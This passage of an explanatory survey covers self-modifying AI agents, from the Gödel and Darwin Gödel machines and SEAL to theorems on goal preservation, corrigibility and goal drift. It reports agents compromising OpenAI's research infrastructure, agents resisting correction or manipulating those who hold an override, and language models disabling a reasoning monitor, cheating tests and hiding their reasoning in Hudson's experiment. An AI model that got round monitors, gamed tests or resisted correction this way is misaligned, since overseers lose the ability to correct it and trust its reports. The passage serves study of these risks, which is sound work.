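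The definition of trust also applies between two agents. If the earlier agent is a human and the later one is an AI system, trust means that the human, knowing how the system decides, wouldn't want to change it. If the roles are reversed, trust means that the system is content to let people make their own decisions, including the decision to modify it or shut it down. The three theorems don't establish trust in either case, because they assume that both agents have the same utility function and prior, and people and AI systems may share neither.

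According to *Abram Demski*, the MATS mentoring programme's description of his research, Demski has put less priority on perfecting decision theory and now studies trust between different agents that do update. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

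## Finding out what an agent can change about itself

On Demski and colleagues' definition, whether an agent trusts its later self depends on which modifications it could make. A theorem can assume a list of these, but for a real agent somebody has to find out what they are, and the answer usually differs between parts of the agent. A coding assistant might be free to rewrite its notes, able to edit its instructions only because nobody protected the file, and unable to access its weights.

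### An inventory by layer

Most of what determines a language-model agent's behaviour falls into six layers. For each layer, an assessor needs to know who can change it, whether the change lasts, whether anyone can undo it, and who approves it. The table gives typical answers.

| Layer | Who can change it | How long a change lasts | How to undo it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Developers, and the agent if it can write to the file | Until the next edit | Restore the old text | A developer, or nobody if the agent can save the file |
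| Memory | The agent, as it works | Until someone deletes the entry | Delete entries, if anyone can tell which ones matter | Usually nobody |
| Tools and surrounding code | Developers, and coding agents with access to their own code | Until the next edit | Restore an earlier version | A reviewer or an automatic test |
| Weights | Developers, and the agent in a few research systems | Until the next update | Load a saved copy | Developers, after testing |
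| Training process | Developers, increasingly using code that AI wrote | In every model that comes out of it | Correct the process and train again | Research staff |
| Successor models | Developers, with help from the current model | As long as anyone runs the successor | Withdraw it, unless copies are public | The company's leadership |

These answers are only a starting point, because a particular agent may have more access than its documentation suggests. It is safer to check on a test copy:

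1. List every file, database and service that the agent's program reads before it acts.
2. Find out which accounts can write to each of them, and whether the agent can use any of those accounts, directly or through another program.
3. Have the agent make a harmless change, such as adding an instruction to end every message with a certain word. Restart it and see whether the change is still there.
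4. Undo the change and compare the agent's behaviour with a record from before.
5. Ask who saw the change before it took effect, and whether they read the change itself or only the agent's summary of it.

The second step is the most likely to reveal something unexpected. Suppose an assistant has permission to edit any file in a company's code repository, and a developer later moves the assistant's instructions there. The assistant can now rewrite its own instructions, though nobody decided to allow this.

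Agents can also get access that nobody gave them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's use of agents in its own research, reports that in July OpenAI discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. An inventory based on the permissions OpenAI meant to grant would have missed this route into the training process.

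### Restoring a file without restoring the behaviour

Tallam uses a slightly different list of five layers: pretraining, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, a written self-description, memory, and updates to the weights during use. The list omits tools and successor models, which is a gap because some self-modifying systems edit little besides their tools. But Tallam's main point applies to any such list. The layers people can read most easily, such as the self-description, are not the ones whose effects are hardest to reverse.

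To compare the layers, Tallam gives each one a score for how much oversight it needs:

$$g = \frac{\mu\,c\,(1-r)}{o+0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects behaviour, $r$ is how reversible a change is, and $o$ is how easily people can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. Tallam's illustrative values for memory give $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.65 / 0.6 \approx 0.61$, and those for the self-description give about 0.02. Weight updates score highest, at 0.90. Since none of these values are measurements, the formula is more useful for reminding people what to ask than for ranking real agents.

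Tallam also ran a small experiment on undoing changes to an agent. The agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, started with a self-description instructing it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one instructing it to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum, and let the agent build up memories from a series of user requests. He then restored the original self-description but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 scored the agent's answers to five difficult questions on a scale from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the decisive style. One question was whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a customer's system.

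The original agent averaged 2.0 and the edited one 7.0. After Tallam restored the self-description, the average fell only to 5.4, so $(5.4-2.0)/(7.0-2.0) = 68\%$ of the shift remained.

However, Tallam didn't test an agent that kept the original self-description throughout and received the same user requests. In those requests, users asked for speed and few caveats, and one said that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. An agent with the original self-description might also have scored about 5.4 because it remembered what its users wanted. The result therefore doesn't show that the edited self-description had a lasting effect through memory. It does show that an inspector who checks only the self-description could find the approved text in place even though the agent behaves quite differently.

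An agent that can change how it learns poses a further problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that receives task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives less weight to the corrections. It still does its job well, and people can still send it corrections, but each one changes its behaviour less than the last. One of the paper's proposed safeguards is to test how sensitive the agent is to a batch of corrections. An assessor could give the same batch to copies of the agent from before and after a self-modification, then compare how much each copy's behaviour changes on related cases that the batch didn't cover.

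### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber first described in 2003, has the strictest approval rule of any self-modifying design. It starts with a program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own code and its utility function. It then runs this loop:

1. The main program carries on with its work while the proof searcher works through possible proofs.
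2. The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to some new program now would have a higher expected utility than carrying on as before.
3. If it finds one, the machine switches to the new program.

"Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search, which might find an even better rewrite later. So if the machine proves that rewriting now is better than carrying on, it has no reason to wait. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense, relative to its axioms and its utility function. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a provably good rewrite could still be harmful.

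The agent can rewrite even its proof searcher, but the current searcher must first approve the change using the current axioms. The agent may therefore run into the Löbian obstacle when a new version would rely on the same proof system.

Nobody has experimental results from a machine like this on practical problems. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no implementation was feasible until powerful language-model agents appeared, and the best-known systems of that kind replace proofs with tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why proofs are so hard to obtain. Even an extra tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model. No available axioms describe a large neural network well enough to prove which will happen.

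### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore have their system try each change and measure the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine works on coding agents, each of which consists of a language model with frozen weights and the program around it. That program contains the agent's prompts, its tools and the order in which it does things. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. From there, the system repeats the following steps:

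1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher test scores are more likely to be chosen, and those that already have many working children are less likely.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own attempts at test problems and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on coding problems.
5. Put the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

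A child doesn't need a good score to enter the archive. Every agent there keeps some chance of becoming a parent, and its score only affects how likely that is. This mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a human engineer might make. For example, agents learned to view and replace individual lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best one.

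Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that newer models have since nearly maxed out SWE-bench, so the final score is less interesting now than what produced it. Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so improvements in the children were never used to make further modifications. Scores rose at first, then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. Both versions finished with lower scores than the full system.

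The Polyglot results also show that selecting agents by score can exaggerate their improvement. During the search, the system tested agents on only 50 problems, and the best agent scored 38.0%. It scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The agent with the highest of many noisy scores is likely to have been somewhat lucky, or to have adapted to those particular problems.

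The agents can change their instructions, tools and surrounding code, but not the weights, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that also rewrite their own training scripts, but they didn't try this. Strictly speaking, each round produces a successor and leaves the parent unchanged in the archive. Changes are easy to undo because the old version is kept, along with a record of every edit. No agent approves its own changes, because a fixed program runs the tests and decides what to keep.

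### SEAL

SEAL reaches a deeper layer. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), where a language model writes the data for updating its own weights. In one experiment, the aim was for the model to absorb the contents of a short text:

1. The model reads the text and writes out some of its implications.
2. A standard training procedure updates the weights on what the model wrote.
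3. The updated model answers questions about the text without being able to see it.
4. The researchers repeat this with many texts and train the model to write more of the kind of data that led to correct answers.

Training on the texts alone gave 33.5% correct answers. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 39.7%, and after two rounds of the fourth step it reached 47.0%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. In a second experiment, a small model had to solve abstract visual puzzles and could choose training settings, such as how fast to learn, as well as how to vary the examples. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, against 20% before it had practised making such choices. (Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that were solvable with the right settings.)

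The model chooses what goes into the update, but it can't choose the training algorithm, the questions or how the researchers score the answers. The weight updates meet the practical test for self-modification, because what the model chooses to write changes the weights that determine its later choices. The fourth step is closer to ordinary training, since the researchers decide what to reward.

Lasting changes to a model's weights, unlike edits to a file, can also weaken what it learned earlier. As the model learned one text after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Loading a saved copy of the weights would undo the damage, but it would also remove everything the model had learned since that copy was saved.

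### Systems that edit the editing procedure

Live-SWE-Agent (2025) changes its tools while working on a problem, so there is no separate testing stage in which someone could review the changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine but judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes both, along with Gödel Agent (2025), which alters its own program while it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* points out that in Gödel Agent and Hyperagents (2026), the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Someone assessing such a system can't assume that its original approval rule still applies.

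*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that some part of a self-modifying system must stay fixed, because modification is something one part of a system does to another, and the part making the change has to stay the same at least while the change takes place. In the Gödel machine, the fixed part is the background against which it proves that a change is beneficial, and in systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is the benchmark.

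The argument is sound for a single change but guarantees little over many changes. Two programs could take turns rewriting each other, with one always staying fixed while the other changes, until nothing of either original was left. So the fixed parts that matter to an assessor are the ones the agent can never change, such as a benchmark on a machine it can't access.

### When a company uses a model to build the next one

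The research systems above are small compared with what AI companies now do with their own models. Anthropic's June 2026 post reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its survey evidence is also weak. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with the company's best model than they would have without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's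 February risk report, partly because METR's own earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

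Claude can also design experiments, at least once people have set the problem. Anthropic asked a group of agents an open question in AI safety: how well can a weaker model supervise a stronger one? In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about \$18,000 of computing. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had also chosen the scoring.

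Anthropic still sees large gaps in its models' ability to choose what to work on. Its evidence of improvement comes from 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged that Mythos Preview would have taken a better next step in 64% of them, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. This doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had done badly.

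OpenAI's measurements are similar. In mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human time. But over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, found very uneven performance. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

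All of this is evidence that AI contributes a great deal to AI research, but not that any of these models modifies itself. If Claude writes part of the training code for a later model, its own weights don't change. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Their position is much like that of an engineer who uses a compiler to build a better compiler, except that AI models also make suggestions.

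The line between using a model as a tool and letting it influence its successor gets harder to draw as models take over more decisions. Suppose a model writes a filter that decides which documents go into its successor's training data. If a researcher specified the filter and checked the result, the model was only a tool. If the model chose the criteria and the researcher approved them after a glance, the model had real influence over the successor. An assessor can ask whether the successor would have been different if the model had chosen differently, and whether anyone would have noticed.

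The approval column is therefore the most important part of the inventory to monitor. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. This seems useful, since Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. But the same family of models now writes most of the code and does part of the checking. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes, and a company in that position will be tempted to review less. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

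Anthropic uses *recursive self-improvement* for the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says it hasn't reached that point. Even then, the older model would be building a new system, not changing itself. Theories of tiling also cover separate successors like this.

### What selection by test score requires of the agent

The Gödel machine has to be reflective and coherent because it must prove that each rewrite is better. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL need much less of either property because they find out whether a change helps by trying it.

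A program doesn't need a representation of itself to improve itself. For example, we could add a test to the program that replaces random characters in its own source file. Before each change, it would copy itself, then run both versions on a set of problems and keep whichever one solved more. Nearly every change would break it or do nothing, but given enough time it could improve.

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are far more efficient than this because they read their own code and logs and make an informed guess about what to fix. That is a form of reflectivity, but it doesn't have to be accurate. If an agent misjudges why it failed, it adds a useless feature, the child scores no better, and the system is less likely to build on that child. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour badly, but such a model could still do well in this system. SEAL's model also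 doesn't have to know in advance which notes it will learn from best, because the researchers reward the notes that worked.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results with other models support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5% of the problems, while the first agent solved 19.0% with the same new model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. Because the improvements carried over to different models, they can't have depended much on detailed knowledge of the original model. They were mostly good tools for editing code, which an outsider could have designed.

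Coherence isn't necessary either. Test scores put the agents in a consistent order, as the chess program's scores do for positions, but that order comes from the fixed program that runs the tests. The coding agent could have circular preferences about films, or about the people it works for, and still write a better file editor. Even the system as a whole doesn't strictly maximize the score, because it chooses parent agents partly at random and sometimes builds on one that scored lower than others.

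An assessor who finds that an agent can rewrite its own code has learned nothing about its preferences or self-knowledge, and has to test for those separately. The same is true of anything else the benchmark doesn't measure. A child agent that fixes more bugs may also have become more careless with users' files, and the selection process won't penalize this if no test problem involves users' files.

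## Predicting whether a self-modifying agent will keep its goals

Theorists have tried to use the way an agent makes decisions to predict whether it will keep its original goals when it rewrites itself, because a benchmark score doesn't show this. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a later version that shares them is more likely to achieve them. Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

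### Three ways to score the future

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and a policy or utility function for the next step. To choose well, it has to estimate future utility. That estimate depends on which utility function the agent uses to score later steps and which policy it expects to follow then. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that differ only in these two respects.

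| Agent | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Wants to | It ends up caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent | It damages itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | It resists correction |

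Let $h_k$ be the history up to and including step $k$, and let $t$ be the present step. The hedonistic agent maximizes the expected value of the first sum below. The other two agents maximize the expected value of the second sum, but they make different predictions about what they will do later.

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k) \qquad\qquad \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$$

### The chess agent

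Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is this reward. The designers want it to find good moves, but a bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that changes its utility function to one that gives every situation a 1.

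Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so the highest possible total is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Suppose also that good play earns an average reward of 0.6 per step and careless play earns 0.1.

The hedonistic agent expects a total of 6 if it keeps playing well. If it enters the command, its new utility function will score every step as 1, for a total of 10, so it enters the command. Theorem 14 shows that no policy gets a higher hedonistic score than one that always makes this change. The theorem also holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts its later moves. That version knows it will play badly after the change, but it still scores every step of those games as 1. Once it has made the change, the agent has no reason to play well, but it may want to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. In the worst case it cares only about surviving, which could make it hard to shut down, but it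 might also not care whether it is shut down.

The ignorant agent expects a total of 6 whether or not it enters the command, because it scores the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later moves. Theorem 15 shows that self-modification makes no difference to the ignorant score, so the agent may or may not enter the command. It would be just as indifferent to a command that erased its knowledge of how bishops move.

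The realistic agent foresees that entering the command will make it play carelessly, and it scores the careless play by its present utility function. It expects 0.6 from the current step and $0.9 \times (0.1 \times 10) = 0.9$ from later steps, for a total of 1.5. It expects 6 if it keeps its utility function, so it doesn't enter the command.

Theorem 16 generalizes this. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the *original* utility function. This is because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse after any of them would lower the total utility it now expects, and an optimal agent wouldn't do that. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a new policy could still act terribly in situations the agent will never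 reach.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard argued that, under some common assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that this earlier result shows only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, and the ignorant agent also has such a policy. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

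The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and calculates expected utilities perfectly. The agent doesn't need to prove that its successor reasons well, so the Löbian obstacle never arises. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't value or dislike modifications for their own sake. Under these assumptions the agent keeps its utility function, but that function may not be what the designers wanted. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, so a realistic version might keep its goal and still tamper with the chess program to get a reward of 1 without winning.

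The ignorant agent shows that coherence and self-modification are not enough to make an agent keep its goals. It maximizes the expected value of one utility function and can change any part of itself, but it doesn't consider how a change will affect its later decisions. This is a gap in its reflectivity, or at least in how it uses that reflectivity. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still choose by the ignorant score, so an agent that correctly describes the effect of an edit may ignore that effect when deciding whether to make the edit.

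### Small mistakes that grow

Real agents don't calculate perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose first choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected total. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, they compare the utility that the agent could still get from that point on with what it will actually get. On average over what might happen, the gap can be as large as

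$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Discounting reduces a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent's error at step 1 is at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The other term is the most utility the agent can lose.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

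| Step | Worst-case loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

Suppose the chess agent considers a rewrite that will make it play perfectly until step 66 and get nothing from step 67 onwards. At step 1, the loss from this seems to be only $0.9^{66} \times 10 \approx 0.0096$. That is within the agent's margin of error, so it might accept the rewrite. If an agent can't modify itself and its choices are within 0.01 of the best at every step, it would never lose more than 0.01.

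The agent has lost almost nothing by its own standards at step 1. The loss matters to people who care about step 67 as much as step 1. These may include the designers, who might have discounted the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Heavier discounting makes the loss grow faster. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss takes about 460 steps to reach 1.

Errors in what the agent knows don't grow like this. Tětek and colleagues show that if a perfect maximizer's utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In this example the limit is 0.2, and it is the same at step 1 and step 1,000. The agent protects its slightly wrong utility function from getting any worse, as theorem 16 implies. If its probabilities are off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65, and this limit doesn't grow either.

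These figures don't show that badly specified goals are safe. They are for a utility function that is never wrong by more than 0.01, and a designer who forgets something important will be much further off. The growing loss is also a worst case rather than a forecast. Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody can correct the agent, and they leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an almost perfect agent will approximately preserve its goals. To stop the loss from growing, something the agent can't rewrite would have to check each new version against the original utility function.

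### The price of keeping a goal

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if it is the wrong one. Everitt and colleagues describe several ways in which this could frustrate its designers:

- If they find a mistake in the utility function and try to fix it, the agent will resist. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts such corrections.
- If they want the agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value, the agent will want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.
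- If they make it try unusual actions to find out how its surroundings work, it may remove this behaviour, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from being overruled. The agent prefers that people be less likely to overrule it, because it may then have to stop pursuing its goal. This is true even if the goal is human welfare, which rules out killing everyone but may not rule out manipulating the few people who hold the override. The argument doesn't establish what the agent would do, since that depends on what it would lose by each option, and it might lose least by obeying. An agent that is unsure of its goal can prefer to keep the override, provided that people use it sensibly.

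An agent can also become hard to correct without any incentive to resist. In 2025, Wang, Dorchen and Jin described a "utility–learning tension", which they summarize in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. An edit that raises an agent's utility can also make it worse at learning from later corrections. A simple learner given 100 corrections has to change a general rule to fit them all, but a learner that has made itself far more flexible can memorize them as exceptions and otherwise behave as before. General guarantees about learning therefore hold after self-modification only if a single limit on flexibility covers every version that the agent could turn itself into.

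Wang and colleagues propose allowing an edit only if it does not lower the agent's utility and leaves the agent able to learn from corrections. The agent must not be able to rewrite these two tests.

The experimental evidence is weak. The researchers trained one small classifier up to a fixed limit and let another train 2.4 times as far. Both were about 91.6% accurate. The same set of corrections then improved accuracy on new cases by 0.50 percentage points in the first classifier and 0.44 in the second, a difference much smaller than the reported variation in either figure. The researchers also decided how far each classifier trained, so neither modified itself.

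### Goals that accept updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove the incentive to resist correction by changing the goal itself. In the main example, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a target. On the way, it passes a tile that may send it a request to shut down. It can refuse the request, or take a detour beforehand to press a button that blocks requests.

Simple fixes backfire. If the designers forbid refusals, the agent takes the detour and presses the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back over the tile to trigger more of them. Hudson's method works as follows:

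1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to pay for some other way of preventing updates.
2. For each action, predict the total utility under the original goal if the agent took that action and refused updates.
3. Reward the agent with this prediction as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.
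4. Add a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts updates.

If $Q(s, a, \text{refuse})$ is the prediction for action $a$ in situation $s$, the new reward is

$$R(s, a) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if the agent accepts updates}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the options in the grid might compare like this:

| Option | Original goal | New goal |
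|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It cares only about its reward for the current action, so it gains nothing from having the same goal tomorrow. This removes the reason for goal preservation behind theorem 16, but the agent still has a reason to avoid harmful changes to itself. If the chess agent had this kind of goal, entering the command would earn it a low reward, because the prediction would include the bad chess that followed.

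Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal accepts updates and, until someone requests one, achieves the original goal as well as before. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation and that the rest of the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has. The method doesn't discourage the agent from interfering with updates if it loses nothing by blocking them, so designers would have to make sure that it always loses something by interfering. To cover agents that build other agents, Hudson adds a penalty for creating incorrigible ones, but this requires knowing which actions create them.

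Hudson gave language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A second model monitored their reasoning and would shut a model down if it planned to cheat. When Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo had the goal of passing the tests and knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time on average. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, but they almost never tried to disguise their reasoning from the monitor (0.1% of the time, down from 17.3%). Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment shows that these models can follow a description of such a goal, not that training would give a model the goal itself.

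### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its original utility function, so they take for granted that losing the goal is a failure. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal on Monday no longer has it on Tuesday, so it doesn't violate this requirement if it then does nothing to achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, and they don't predict that agents will drop their goals.

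In the LessWrong discussion of the paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic simplified an example about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is giving up something necessary for it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They answer that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail at it while the agent still has the goal, and that afterwards the goal is no longer the agent's. The critic replied that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, regardless of when the failure happens.

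Another commenter put the disagreement in terms close to those of Everitt and colleagues. On this account, an agent that judges future states by its present values will protect those values, while one that judges each state by the values it will have then would rather switch to values that are easy to satisfy. Southan replied that the argument assumes neither way of judging. An agent could foresee that it will no longer have the goal and, for that reason, count the failure to achieve it as irrelevant. It would then see no loss in dropping the goal.

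The critic's objection seems right for an agent that wants the wall to be blue even if it later stops caring about the colour, but it fails for an agent that wants only to succeed at whatever it is trying to do at the time. Someone predicting an agent's behaviour therefore has to find out which kind of goal it has, and can't infer this from the agent's rationality alone. Southan found it plausible that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons, such as being built to judge the future by their present values.

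In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are chosen at random and uses decision theory to ask what it would tend to do. Clark reports that Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires, but no guarantee that the agent will preserve them.

### Drift without any change to the weights

Researchers cannot directly observe a language model's utility function, so they give the model a goal and measure how far its behaviour departs from it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) does this with a simulated stock-trading job. The agent's instructions set one goal, such as profit, while other messages push it towards a competing goal, such as lower emissions. An agent can drift by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell ones that no longer fit its goal.

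Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measure drift at each step as

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in stocks that fit the goal} - \text{money in stocks that don't}}{\text{total budget}}$$

An agent with all its money in the right stocks scores 0, and one with a quarter of its money in the wrong stocks scores 0.25. Over 30 steps of pressure to reduce emissions, GPT-4o mini drifted away from profit, but all the newer models stayed at or near 0.

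Newer models did worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each newer model the record of GPT-4o mini's 30 steps and had it continue for another 10. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, although both had kept to the goal when they started without that record. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently. In a longer test that switched from one goal to the other, several models recognized the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

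A record of past behaviour can also keep an agent pursuing an old goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had a model work towards profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to ask for lower emissions. With reasoning off, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The models may not have noticed that the instructions had changed, so this behaviour needn't involve any wish to protect the goal, although it would look to a developer like resistance to correction.

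None of these models modified itself, and the tests ended after a few dozen steps. The results are still relevant to self-modifying agents because an agent that saves its own history can pass its mistakes on to a later version. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps the old memory could have the same problem, and wouldn't find it by testing the new model with an empty memory.

### Safety after self-modification

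In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents before and after they changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). In most of these experiments, the agents were only trying to get better at ordinary tasks. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful tasks in three of the experiments. The figures for weight changes come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

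| What changed | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (a coding system based on Qwen2.5-72B) | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Weights (SEAgent, which operates a computer) | 39.5% | 55.3% | no figure |

The coding agent's memory contained strategies it had drawn from fixing software bugs. With these in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. The fix was an instruction to treat the memories as references rather than rules. In the second system, an automatic search had found a workflow that wrote three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

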